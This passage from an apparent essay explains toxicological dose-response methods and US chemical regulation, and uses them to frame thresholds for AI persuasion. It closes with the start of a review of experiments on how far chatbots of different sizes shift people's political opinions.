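In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing this dose by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for food additives. Toxicologists still widely use this factor of 100. According to the encyclopedia article *Safety Factors*, they now often explain it as a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than the test animals, multiplied by another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others. Dourson and Stara (1983) list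 other reasons toxicologists had given for the same number, including the small number of animals in each test, the difficulty of estimating what people eat, and the chance that chemicals in the diet reinforce each other. Since toxicologists justified the same number in such different ways, it was probably more a sensible round figure than the result of a calculation.

Assessors can divide by more than 100 if the experiment was short or important data are missing. They call the divisors uncertainty factors, and the EPA calls the result a reference dose. The name "uncertainty factor" is a little misleading, because much of the hundredfold margin may cover real differences in sensitivity. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats, and the most sensitive people are ten times as sensitive as the average person, dividing by 100 leaves the most sensitive people no margin.

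Basing limits on no-effect levels also gives companies a reason to run small experiments. Suppose a dose damages the liver in 5% of rats, and untreated rats never have this damage. A group of 10 rats has a 60% chance of containing no damaged livers, but a group of 50 has only an 8% chance. A company that tests fewer animals is therefore more likely to miss the harm and get a higher limit. Even if none of the 50 rats has liver damage, the true risk could be nearly 6%. A persuasion threshold based on the absence of a statistically significant effect would have the same problem, since a developer could pass by recruiting too few participants.

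### Benchmark doses

A benchmark dose avoids most of this problem. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results from all the groups and read off the dose that produces a chosen amount of harm, often 10% extra risk. Extra risk is the increase in risk as a share of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy:

extra risk = (risk at the dose − background risk) ÷ (1 − background risk)

If 20% of untreated rats develop tumours, 10% extra risk means that 28% of treated rats do. Toxicologists usually use the lower end of the confidence interval around the benchmark dose. A small or noisy experiment has a wider interval and therefore leads to a lower permitted dose, which gives a company that wants a higher limit a reason to run a better study.

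Toxicologists calculate downwards from a point of departure, the lowest dose with usable data, which can be either a no-effect level or a benchmark dose. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) advise that an ordinary cancer experiment with about 50 animals per group can support estimates down to an extra risk of between 1% and 10%. Human studies can go below 1% because they are larger. Within the range these studies cover, the common mathematical curves give similar answers. Regulators usually care about risks thousands of times smaller, where the curves diverge.

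### A straight line to zero

For carcinogens with no assumed threshold, the EPA's guidelines replace the unknown part of the curve with a straight line from the point of departure to zero. The slope of this line is the slope factor:

slope factor = extra risk at the point of departure ÷ dose at the point of departure

permitted dose = tolerated risk ÷ slope factor

The regulator has to choose how much risk to tolerate. The guidelines give a one-in-a-million increase in lifetime risk as an example. That is about 70 times stricter than Britain's "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million per year.

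The EPA treats the slope factor as an upper bound because the calculation starts from the lower end of a confidence interval and because the true curve often runs below a straight line at low doses. But the line includes no general allowance for some adults being more sensitive than others, whereas the division method includes a factor of ten for this.

### One chemical, two limits

Suppose the point of departure is 10 mg/kg a day and the extra risk at that dose is 10%. This example leaves out the conversion from animal to human doses, which the EPA does separately.

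| Assumption | Calculation | Permitted dose (mg/kg a day) | For a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect threshold | 10 ÷ 100 | 0.1 | 7 mg a day |
| No effect threshold | Slope factor: 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01; permitted dose: 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.007 mg a day |

The data are the same in both rows, so the thousandfold difference comes from the assumptions. If the straight line is correct, lifelong exposure at the permitted dose of 0.1 mg/kg would cause one extra cancer per 1,000 people. If there is a threshold at 1 mg/kg, the limit of 0.0001 mg/kg is ten thousand times lower than it needs to be.

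Part of the gap comes from how much risk the regulator tolerates, not from the shape of the curve. Following the straight line down to a one-in-a-million risk amounts to dividing the point of departure by 100,000. A regulator who believed in the straight line but tolerated a risk of 1 in 1,000 would divide by 100 and reach the same limit as one who believed in a threshold. Regulators have to state the tolerated risk when they use the straight-line method, but not when they use the division method, because the limit it produces is supposed to be safe.

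### How a population can have no threshold

The case for dividing by 100 is that bodies can break down small amounts of poison, repair tissue and replace dead cells, so each person plausibly has a dose below which a chemical does no harm. But a population may not have such a dose, even if each person in it does.

We can model each person as having a threshold *t*, the total load at which that person falls ill. The load includes everything that pushes the body towards the illness, such as other chemicals, age and existing disease. For simplicity, we assume everyone already carries the same background load, *b*, so anyone with a threshold below *b* is already ill. The density of thresholds, *f*(*t*), is the share of the population per unit of load whose thresholds lie around *t*.

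Now a new chemical adds a small dose, *d*, to everyone's load. The people it makes ill are those with thresholds between *b* and *b* + *d*. On a graph of *f*, they are the area of a strip that is *d* wide and about *f*(*b*) high:

share of people newly ill ≈ *f*(*b*) × *d*

Halving the dose halves the width of the strip and roughly halves the number of people harmed, however small the dose. The population has an effect threshold only if *f* is zero just above *b*, meaning that nobody is close to falling ill.

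Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the background load is 60. Then *f*(60) is about 0.0027, and 2,275 people in every 100,000 are ill before they are exposed to the chemical.

| Added dose | New cases per 100,000, by the formula | New cases, exact | New cases if the background were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 27 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 270 | 284 | 0.008 |
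| 10 | 2,700 | 4,406 | 0.3 |

The last column keeps the same people and their thresholds but removes their background load, and the chemical then harms almost nobody. Differences between people therefore make small doses harmful only if some people are already near their limit.

The statistician Kenny Crump and three colleagues made a general version of this argument for cancer in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment* (1976). They showed that if a chemical adds to a process that already causes cancers, the response at low doses is linear under almost any model. They also found that, in models where cancer develops in several stages, a straight line must be quite accurate as long as the chemical causes fewer cancers than occur without it. The bell-curve example is similar. The formula is 5% too low at a dose of 1, where new cases are far fewer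 than existing ones, and 39% too low at a dose of 10, where new cases outnumber existing ones.

For persuasion, the background load would be all the campaigning that voters have already seen, and *f*(*b*) would depend on how many of them are close to switching their vote. The number of votes that a slightly more persuasive chatbot changed would therefore depend on the electorate as well as the model.

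### From cancer to other diseases

For decades regulators applied the no-threshold assumption mainly to cancer and assumed thresholds for other diseases. In 2009 the US National Research Council report *Science and Decisions* challenged that division. It argued that background exposures and differences between people can make a population's dose-response curve linear for other diseases too. It also objected that regulators can't use a reference dose to estimate how many people will be harmed by exposures above it, or how much lowering exposure would help.

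A 2007 workshop had reached similar conclusions. Its published account, *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, accepted that individuals may have thresholds but considered thresholds less certain for large populations, citing human studies of lead, ozone, fine particles and secondhand smoke. Rhomberg (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, objected that the workshop had made only a cursory case for abandoning a basic tenet of toxicology. Burke, Dominici and colleagues (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses*, replied that the choice of curve for a population should reflect people's varying sensitivity and their other exposures, as well as how the chemical works.

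Two years later, Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*. Their main objection is biological. A mutation either happens or doesn't, and one mutated cell can multiply into a tumour, so it makes sense that a tiny dose could occasionally cause a whole case of cancer. Most other diseases involve the failure of an organ or control system made of vast numbers of cells. Living things constantly correct small disturbances, so a tiny dose may not shift a person's internal state at all. In terms of the formula, *d* would never be added to *b*. They argue that the opposing view implies a millionth of a gram of aspirin would cause internal bleeding in somebody.

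This objection challenges the weakest step in the derivation, the assumption that the dose adds to the load. In the aspirin example, the fact that nobody has noticed an extra bleed isn't strong evidence, because one more among hundreds of millions of people taking a minute dose would be impossible to detect. Rhomberg and colleagues also say that sick people form distinct groups and do not shade gradually into the healthy population. That is true of many diseases but hard to believe of all of them, since blood pressure and lung function vary smoothly from person to person and doctors have to choose where illness begins.

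A similar self-correction may occur in persuasion. If a chatbot slightly shifts people's opinions but they return to their old views within a few days, small doses would not build up, and the derivation would fail for the same reason.

Another objection, from Rhomberg and colleagues, is that differences in people's sensitivity would stretch the dose-response curve without making it straight. If one person absorbs three times as much of a chemical as another and breaks it down five times more slowly, the two differences multiply to fifteenfold. Many such factors multiplied together produce a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. They are right that variation alone doesn't make the curve straight, as the zero-background column shows. But a lognormal distribution has a positive density at any background load above zero, so the formula still holds if the new dose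 adds to that load.

### Trouble in the tail

Nobody can confirm that sensitivity is lognormal at the extremes. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, tested the assumption by fitting three distributions to each of 198 datasets on how people's bodies process chemicals. The lognormal was the best fit for only 38 datasets, though the three distributions usually fitted almost equally well.

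The choice of curve makes a great difference at low doses. *Science and Decisions* had used a lognormal curve to find the dose of sodium azide, a toxic chemical, that would harm one person in 100,000. Crump and colleagues drew another common curve, a gamma distribution, that agreed closely with the first over most of the observable range. Under the gamma curve, the same dose would harm one person in 100. They concluded that a straight line is probably the least uncertain way to put an upper bound on risk. They also argued that even if a population has a threshold, nobody can generally locate it without assumptions that can't be checked.

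Measurement error can hide a threshold even in human studies. Rhomberg and colleagues describe a simulation of deaths from air pollution in which everyone had the same strict threshold. The simulation estimated each person's exposure from a central monitoring station, with errors about as large as those in real studies. The resulting curve looked straight. A straight line in air pollution data is therefore only weak evidence against a threshold, though it isn't evidence for one either. The problem should be smaller for lead, because researchers can measure it in each child's blood.

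Rhomberg and colleagues also warn against a misuse of the population argument, and *Science and Decisions* agrees with them on this point. The argument implies a straight line very close to zero, but not that the same line continues up to the point of departure. In the bell-curve example, a line from the result at a dose of 10 down to zero predicts 441 cases at a dose of 1, when the true number is 284. The error could be much larger for a chemical whose curve bends sharply. The slope near zero depends on how many people are already close to illness, which an experiment on healthy rats can't show.

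Chiu, one of Crump's co-authors, later developed a method with Slob that depends less on whether a threshold exists. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose-Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015), regulators choose how large an effect on a person matters, what share of people may suffer it, and how confident they want to be, and the method estimates the matching dose. In the paper's examples, which allowed 1% of the population to be affected, the top of the 90% confidence interval for the dose was 40 to 60 times the bottom. So even at a 1% risk, the permitted dose depends heavily on how much confidence the regulator demands.

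### Letting the mechanism decide

In its guidelines, the EPA tries to settle the choice between the two methods by looking at how a chemical causes cancer. It calls this the mode of action, the chain of events from the chemical's first contact with a cell to a tumour. The guidelines recommend the straight line if the chemical damages DNA directly, or if people's existing exposure is close to the level that sets off the process. The second condition is the population argument in another form.

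The guidelines allow a reference dose instead if there is enough evidence to establish the mode of action and to conclude that it isn't linear at low doses. Chloroform, for example, kills liver and kidney cells in rodents at high doses, and tumours arise as the tissue repeatedly grows back. A dose too small to kill cells should not start this process, so the EPA treats a dose low enough to avoid the cell damage as low enough to avoid the cancer. Some chemicals cause cancer by killing cells at high doses and by causing mutations at low ones. Assessors may then use both methods, because the tumours seen at high doses are weak evidence of the risk at low doses.

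If nobody knows how a chemical causes cancer, the EPA assumes by default that the risk rises in a straight line from zero dose. For other diseases the default is still a reference dose, even though the EPA's newer guidelines for those diseases no longer assume a true threshold, because the agency found it too difficult to tell a threshold from a curve that merely flattens out. The choice of default matters most when evidence is scarce, as it is for persuasion. Someone who applied the EPA's cancer rule would treat persuasion as harmful at every dose until there was good evidence otherwise, while someone who applied its rule for liver damage would start by assuming that some doses are safe.

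This choice matters for formaldehyde, a gas given off by some furniture and building materials. According to ProPublica, the EPA had told its scientists for almost 40 years to assume a linear risk for chemicals that, like formaldehyde, cause cancer by damaging DNA. In a December 2025 draft, the agency switched to a threshold approach (EPA, 2025). It still concluded that enough formaldehyde over a long enough time can cause cancer, but it argued that a limit low enough to prevent eye and airway irritation would also protect against cancer, so a separate calculation of cancer risk was unnecessary. The EPA cited the recommendations of its scientific advisers and took public comments until 2 February 2026. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco objected that the draft assumes there is no cancer risk below a certain level.

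The EPA's reasoning works if formaldehyde causes cancer only at doses that also cause irritation. If some of the risk comes from direct damage to DNA, people exposed below the irritation limit still face a risk, which could be large or negligible. The draft leaves out the calculation that would show how large it is.

### The European margin of exposure

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, avoids both methods for substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA. It doesn't declare any dose safe, and it doesn't trust a straight line to predict the number of cancers. Instead it compares the point of departure with the amount people actually consume:

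margin of exposure = point of departure ÷ actual exposure

If people consume 0.002 mg/kg a day of the chemical in the worked example, the margin is 10 ÷ 0.002, or 5,000. EFSA advised in 2005 that a margin of 10,000 or more is of low concern when the point of departure is a benchmark dose for 10% extra risk in animals. The 10,000 is the usual factor of 100 multiplied by another 100, which allows for differences in how people's cells control and repair damage and for the point of departure itself being a harmful dose.

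In 2015 EFSA applied this method to acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food. The point of departure was 0.17 mg/kg a day. The margin was about 425 for the average adult and only 50 for the toddlers who eat the most acrylamide. EFSA therefore considered acrylamide a concern, even though human studies had not shown that it causes cancer.

The margin of 10,000 is a trigger level that implies a tolerated risk, even if no one states it. In the worked example, it corresponds to 0.001 mg/kg a day, at which a straight line would predict one cancer in 100,000 people. That is ten times the dose the straight-line method permits and a hundredth of the dose the division method permits. EFSA's method still has a practical advantage over both because it includes actual exposure. A chemical can become a concern when people consume more of it, even if its potency has not changed. A capability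 threshold for persuasion does not take exposure into account.

But the margin accounts for how much of the chemical each person consumes, not how many people consume it. It is 5,000 whether a thousand people eat the chemical or a hundred million, although if risk rises in a straight line with dose, the larger group would have 100,000 times as many cancers.

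## What the law did about chemicals with no known safe level

A toxicologist who assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose can calculate the dose that would give one person in a million cancer. Lawmakers must decide whether one in a million is too many. In the United States, Congress and the courts have decided this differently for food, workplaces, air and drinking water.

| What the law covers | What regulators must do | Where cost counts |
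|---|---|---|
| Food additives (1958) | Refuse anything that causes cancer in people or animals | Nowhere |
| Workplace chemicals (1970) | Show a significant risk, then reduce it as far as feasible | In deciding what is feasible |
| Toxic industrial emissions (1970) | Bring the risk to an acceptable level, then add a margin | In the margin |
| Common air pollutants (1970) | Protect public health with a margin of safety | Only in carrying out the standard |
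| Drinking water (1974) | State an ideal level, then set a limit as close to it as feasible | In the limit |

### Zero tolerance for food additives

In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a new food additive was safe before they sold it. James Delaney, a representative from New York, secured a clause that forbids regulators from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The Delaney Clause has no minimum dose, so an additive that gives rats tumours when it makes up a twentieth of their diet is illegal in any quantity.

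The rule was easier to apply in 1958, when chemists could not detect very small traces and scientists knew of few carcinogens. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the history of chemical regulation, describes how laboratories later learned to detect substances at parts per billion, so regulators had to judge hundreds of chemicals without the data they needed.

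The best-known test of the clause was saccharin. In 1977 Canadian researchers reported bladder tumours in rats that ate the sweetener as 5% of their diet, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban. Critics pointed out that a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to get a comparable dose. But the FDA calculated that if every American drank one can a day, up to 1,200 people a year might get bladder cancer.

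But saccharin was the only artificial sweetener left on the American market, because regulators had banned cyclamate in 1969. Diabetics and dieters protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later traced the rat tumours to a process in the rat bladder that doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The ban would have been a mistake, but nobody knew that when Congress blocked it. Congress acted because people wanted saccharin and the clause gave the FDA no way to take that demand into account.

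The clause was equally strict about trivial risks. Under a matching clause for colourings, the FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes with estimated lifetime cancer risks of 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the risks were tiny but held that the law allowed no exception.

The Delaney Clause covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, but the EPA could weigh risks against benefits for raw food, so a residue could be legal on a tomato and illegal in tomato paste. The clause also kept out new pesticides with a slight cancer risk while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use on raw crops.

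In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The new standard is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's combined exposure through food, water and use at home. For carcinogens assumed to have no threshold, the EPA has generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of about one in a million. Congress made the law stricter in other ways by requiring the EPA to assess together the pesticides that harm the body in the same way, and normally to add a tenfold safety margin for children.

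Zero tolerance therefore lasted 38 years for pesticides, and it still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a food dye that causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that the agency says does not occur in humans. Few people objected, since manufacturers can colour sweets with something else. A ban at any dose causes little disruption when the product is easy to replace, but saccharin was hard to replace in 1977.

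### Significant risk at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, treated carcinogens nearly as strictly. It assumed that no dose was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set each limit at the lowest level that companies could reach without ruining the industry. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many industrial products, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

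The Supreme Court struck down the new limit two years later in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens (1980) called the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best". One company study had recorded three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when researchers would have expected 0.2, but the three had probably worked with other carcinogens too. OSHA estimated that industry would have to invest about $266 million, spend up to $205 million more in the first year, and then pay $34 million a year. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. In one part of the oil industry, the initial cost was $82,000 for each worker protected.

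Stevens held that OSHA must first show that the existing limit more likely than not leaves a significant risk. He wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", because people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour that is 2% benzene.

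Those examples differ by a factor of a million, so they left OSHA with wide discretion. The ruling mattered more because it moved the burden of proof to the agency. OSHA had relied on the lack of proof that 10 ppm was safe, and such proof is nearly impossible to get at low doses. Stevens still let the agency use cautious assumptions and did not require anything close to scientific certainty.

OSHA might have met this test with an industry witness's estimate, which it rejected because it thought nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. The witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, which is not far from Stevens' example of a significant risk. Most of those workers breathed much less than 10 ppm, so the risk at that limit would have been higher.

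OSHA's eventual estimate was far larger. In 1987 the agency calculated that exposure to 10 ppm of benzene over a working life would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against about 10 at 1 ppm, and it adopted the 1 ppm limit again. That limit has lasted, but the 10 ppm limit had stayed in force for nine extra years. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* reports that Stevens said during oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

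Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can require whatever reduction is feasible, without showing that the limit is worth its cost. The Supreme Court left the cost question open in the benzene case and settled it in its 1981 cotton dust ruling. But proving a significant risk for each chemical is slow. In 1989 OSHA tried to update the limits for hundreds of substances in a single rule, and in 1992 an appeals court threw the rule out because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each one. Many American workplace limits still date from around 1971.

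The benzene rule also had a lower trigger level, which nobody challenged. Employers whose workers breathed more than 0.5 ppm had to measure exposures regularly and offer medical examinations, even if exposures were under the limit. Stevens liked this arrangement because the results could show that OSHA had set the limit too high, and could identify unusually sensitive workers before they suffered permanent damage.

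### Acceptable risk, then a margin

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, causes a rare liver cancer. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to limit emissions of such pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". The agency doubted that any level was safe, but a limit of zero could have closed the industry, so it required the best available control technology. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that if no level is safe, the law requires zero emissions.

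The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in 1987. Relying on the benzene decision, it held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so the EPA did not have to ban emissions. But the agency first had to decide, on health grounds alone, what risk was acceptable. It could consider cost and technology only afterward, when choosing how much further to go to provide the ample margin of safety.

In 1989 the EPA set numerical risk levels for the two steps. It first presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below one in a million, and in this second step it may stop when further cuts cost too much. The first figure is stricter than the public limit for radiation. Someone who received that limit every year for 70 years would face a risk of 1 in 250.

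Both figures describe the risk to one person, which can lead to odd priorities. Suppose plant A exposes 100 neighbours to a lifetime risk of 2 in 10,000, and plant B exposes 10 million people to a risk of one in a million. A is expected to cause 0.02 cancers and B to cause 10. Under the benchmarks, A must cut its emissions almost regardless of cost, and B need not cut its emissions further. There are good reasons of fairness not to excuse A for having few neighbours, but a regulator who wanted to prevent the most cancers would start with B.

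The two-step test is still used. In 1990 Congress required industry to first install effective controls for nearly 200 pollutants, and kept the test for judging the risk that remains. This removed much of the delay, because the EPA no longer had to settle how dangerous a pollutant was before requiring any controls.

### Clean air without a safe level

For common pollutants such as lead and fine particles, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". That wording fits a pollutant that is harmless below some level, since the EPA can find that level and set the standard below it.

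The first lead standard, from 1978, followed this pattern. The EPA judged that a child was safe with up to 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. To keep 99.5% of children below that, the average had to be no more than 15. Food, water and other sources accounted for about 12, which left 3 for air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air (µg/m³) added about 2 to a child's blood level, so the limit was 1.5 µg/m³. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standard in 1980 and ruled that the EPA may not consider cost when setting such standards.

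Later studies found that lead lowers children's IQ at much smaller doses, with no sign of a threshold. When the EPA revised the standard in 2008, it therefore had to decide how much harm to accept. It settled on an average loss of no more than about two IQ points from airborne lead among highly exposed children. By then it estimated that each µg/m³ added 7 to a child's blood level, and that each unit in the blood cost 1.75 points:

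0.15 µg/m³ × 7 × 1.75 ≈ 1.8 IQ points

The new limit was 0.15 µg/m³, a tenth of the old one. The EPA had to specify how much loss was tolerable to set it, but did not have to identify a level below which there was no effect.

Fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, come from fires, engines, dust and industry. In 1997 the EPA set its first limit for them, an annual average of 15 µg/m³, and trucking companies and other businesses challenged it. An appeals court agreed that the EPA had failed to explain "how much is too much". Writing for the Supreme Court in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), Justice Scalia replied that a law doesn't have to answer that question. He accepted for the sake of argument that fine particles and ozone do some harm at any concentration above zero, so that the EPA has to make "judgments of degree". The standard must be neither stricter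 nor looser than public health requires.

Scalia also confirmed that the EPA may not consider cost. The companies argued that an expensive standard could damage health by closing industries and impoverishing their workers. He agreed, but found that Congress had dealt with this elsewhere in the Act, which lets states consider cost when they decide which sources must cut emissions and allows some deadlines to be extended.

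If every reduction prevents some deaths, health alone gives no reason to stop before zero. The EPA can't consider cost when it chooses a stopping point, so it generally sets the limit just below the lowest average pollution level at which its key studies have found harm. In 2024 that level was 9.3 µg/m³, and the agency lowered the limit from 12 to 9. In 2020, a different administrator averaged the levels in the American studies that relied on air monitors, got 13.5, and left the limit at 12.

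After a change of government, the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 limit, partly because the agency had ignored cost. The judges refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). They held that *Whitman* still bars the EPA from considering cost and that 9 was a reasonable choice, though not the only one the evidence could support. The EPA does calculate the costs and benefits of its standards, but it may not use them to set the limit. According to *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win* (Jones, 2026), the agency projected that the lower limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits by 2032.

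When a limit follows the evidence, cleaner air can lead to a stricter limit, because researchers can then study people exposed to lower levels. If they find harm there, the limit falls again. In Coleman, Kuhn and colleagues' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Kentucky and other states ask the Supreme Court to review the 2026 decision. They note that average concentrations fell from 13.5 to 7.6 µg/m³ over two decades, and argue that both scientific uncertainty and the cost of compliance grow as the limit falls. They are probably right about cost, and under this approach cost can never end the tightening. The new limit has had little practical effect so far. A district court has given the EPA until February 2027 to decide which areas meet it.

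### A goal of zero and a feasible limit

American drinking-water law sets two numbers for each contaminant. The first is an unenforceable goal, the level at which no known or expected harm occurs, with a margin of safety. For carcinogens with no known safe dose, the EPA sets this goal at zero. The second is an enforceable limit, set as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. Since 1996, the EPA may also set a looser limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify its costs.

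The EPA applied this approach in April 2024 to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. For the two best studied, PFOA and PFOS, it set goals of zero but limits of 4 parts per trillion, because that is about the lowest concentration laboratories can measure reliably. Water at 3.9 parts per trillion is therefore legal, but the goal of zero means the EPA does not consider it harmless.

The EPA set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three others: PFHxS, PFNA and a chemical known as GenX. It also limited mixtures of these three and a fourth, PFBS, by dividing each concentration by a reference level and adding up the results. Water with 6 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 6 of PFNA is within both individual limits, but it fails as a mixture:

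6 ÷ 10 + 6 ÷ 10 = 1.2, which is above the permitted total of 1

The agency estimated that the whole rule would cost about $1.5 billion a year, roughly equal to the benefits it could put in dollars. Utilities and industry groups sued, and the current administration wants to keep only part of the rule. On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed giving water systems until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS, and removing the other limits, including the one for mixtures. It had already asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel those other limits without a full hearing. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the judges declined in January and heard the case in September. Neither proposal was final by 21 November, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026), so the 2024 requirements still stood.

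The EPA has delayed its limits on PFOA and PFOS even though its goal for both is zero. The delay is easier to judge because the EPA did not call the limit of 4 parts per trillion safe, so people can see that the agency is trading health against time and money.

### The Red Book

Applying any of these laws requires an estimate of risk. By the early 1980s, American agencies were producing very different estimates from the same studies because they used different methods to calculate the effects of low doses. Congress asked for advice, and in 1983 a committee of the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

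The committee distinguished estimating the harm (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). In the four steps of assessment, scientists ask whether a chemical can cause harm, how the harm changes with dose, and how much of the chemical people receive, and then combine the answers into an estimate of risk. The committee feared that if agencies mixed assessment with management, they would adjust the science to suit the policy and then present the policy as if it followed from the science.

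The separation can't be complete, because assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with default assumptions, such as whether to draw a straight line to zero. In the previous section's example, that choice changed the permitted dose a thousandfold. The committee recognised this and wanted agencies to write down their defaults in advance, where others could criticise them. It asked for a clear distinction between the two tasks but did not insist that separate organisations do them.

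The 2026 essay on forever chemicals concludes that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. It raises the same concern about AI developers, whose choice of tests may decide in advance whether a model looks fit for release. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, went further and dismissed risk assessment as "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". He thought that endlessly refining the numbers would become an excuse for not acting on obvious harms. OSHA's record on workplace limits shows that this danger is real, but OSHA also had to defend its benzene limit in court, and succeeded only after it had quantified the risk.

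### The EPA changes who assesses chemicals

The EPA had given much of this work to a single group, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). Created in 1985, IRIS estimated how dangerous individual chemicals are and at what dose. From 1996 it was part of the agency's research office. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, the EPA said on its website that it had deliberately put IRIS there to keep the assessments impartial and independent of the offices that set standards.

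On 27 April 2026 the agency's deputy administrator ended that arrangement. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, Fotouhi (2026) told the offices that regulate air, water, chemicals and land to carry out all four steps themselves and to review earlier decisions that had relied on IRIS. Two months before, the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, had called for an end to IRIS (Bloomberg Government, *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values*, 2026).

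Fotouhi, like the critics of hidden defaults, regards the choice of a dose-response curve as a "science policy" judgement. He concludes that the offices responsible for policy should make it. Those offices do work under laws with different requirements, and the pesticide office has long done its own assessments, but a chemical has the same effect on the body whichever law applies. If the air office assumes a threshold and the water office assumes that risk is proportional to dose for the same chemical, the EPA will recreate the confusion that led to the Red Book.

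His complaint about caution is stronger. IRIS made cautious assumptions at each step, and their effects multiply. If three independent factors of similar spread each have a 5% chance of being higher than assumed, the chance that their combined effect is higher than assumed is only about 1 in 450. Regulators may want that much protection, but they should know they are getting it. The research office could have made this clear by publishing a central estimate next to the cautious one.

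Fotouhi's main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and manufacturers depend on to sterilise medical equipment. Critics say the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than the amount the human body produces naturally. The value may still be reasonable. Suppose it is the exposure that adds a one-in-a-million cancer risk, and risk is proportional to dose. The body's own ethylene oxide would then cause cancer in at least 1 person in 100. That is high, perhaps too high, but it is possible because roughly four in ten Americans get cancer at some point. A natural background can even strengthen the case for a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, as the bell-curve example in the previous section showed.

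Fotouhi also cites a March 2026 proposal in which the EPA found that two of the uncertain choices behind the IRIS value could make ethylene oxide look up to five times as dangerous as it is. A difference that large can decide whether a plant passes the acceptable-risk test. A sterilising plant fails if its most exposed neighbour has an estimated lifetime risk of 3 in 10,000, but passes if that estimate is divided by five, even though its emissions are the same.

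The memo formalised a change the EPA had already largely made. ProPublica reported that the agency had moved most of the dozens of IRIS scientists to other jobs over the previous year, and had refused to publish an assessment of PFNA that they finished in April 2025. PFNA is one of the PFAS whose drinking-water limits the EPA now proposes to remove.

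## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Persuasion researchers can experiment on people, whereas toxicologists mostly rely on rats. Since late 2024, persuasion studies have tested chatbots on more than 100,000 participants.

The dose of AI persuasion can increase through potency, when the model becomes more capable, or through exposure, when more people talk to it or each person talks to it for longer or more often. Researchers have mostly compared models with one another, so they know much more about potency than about exposure.

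### Larger models

In the largest experiments so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

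The largest models had used more than 10,000 times as much training compute as the smallest. Each tenfold increase went with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.13):

extra points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

This relationship is a straight line only on a graph whose horizontal axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase in compute. On an ordinary scale, the curve flattens. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units and adds 1.59 points. The next 1.59 points take another 90 units, so each of those units adds a tenth as much persuasion on average.

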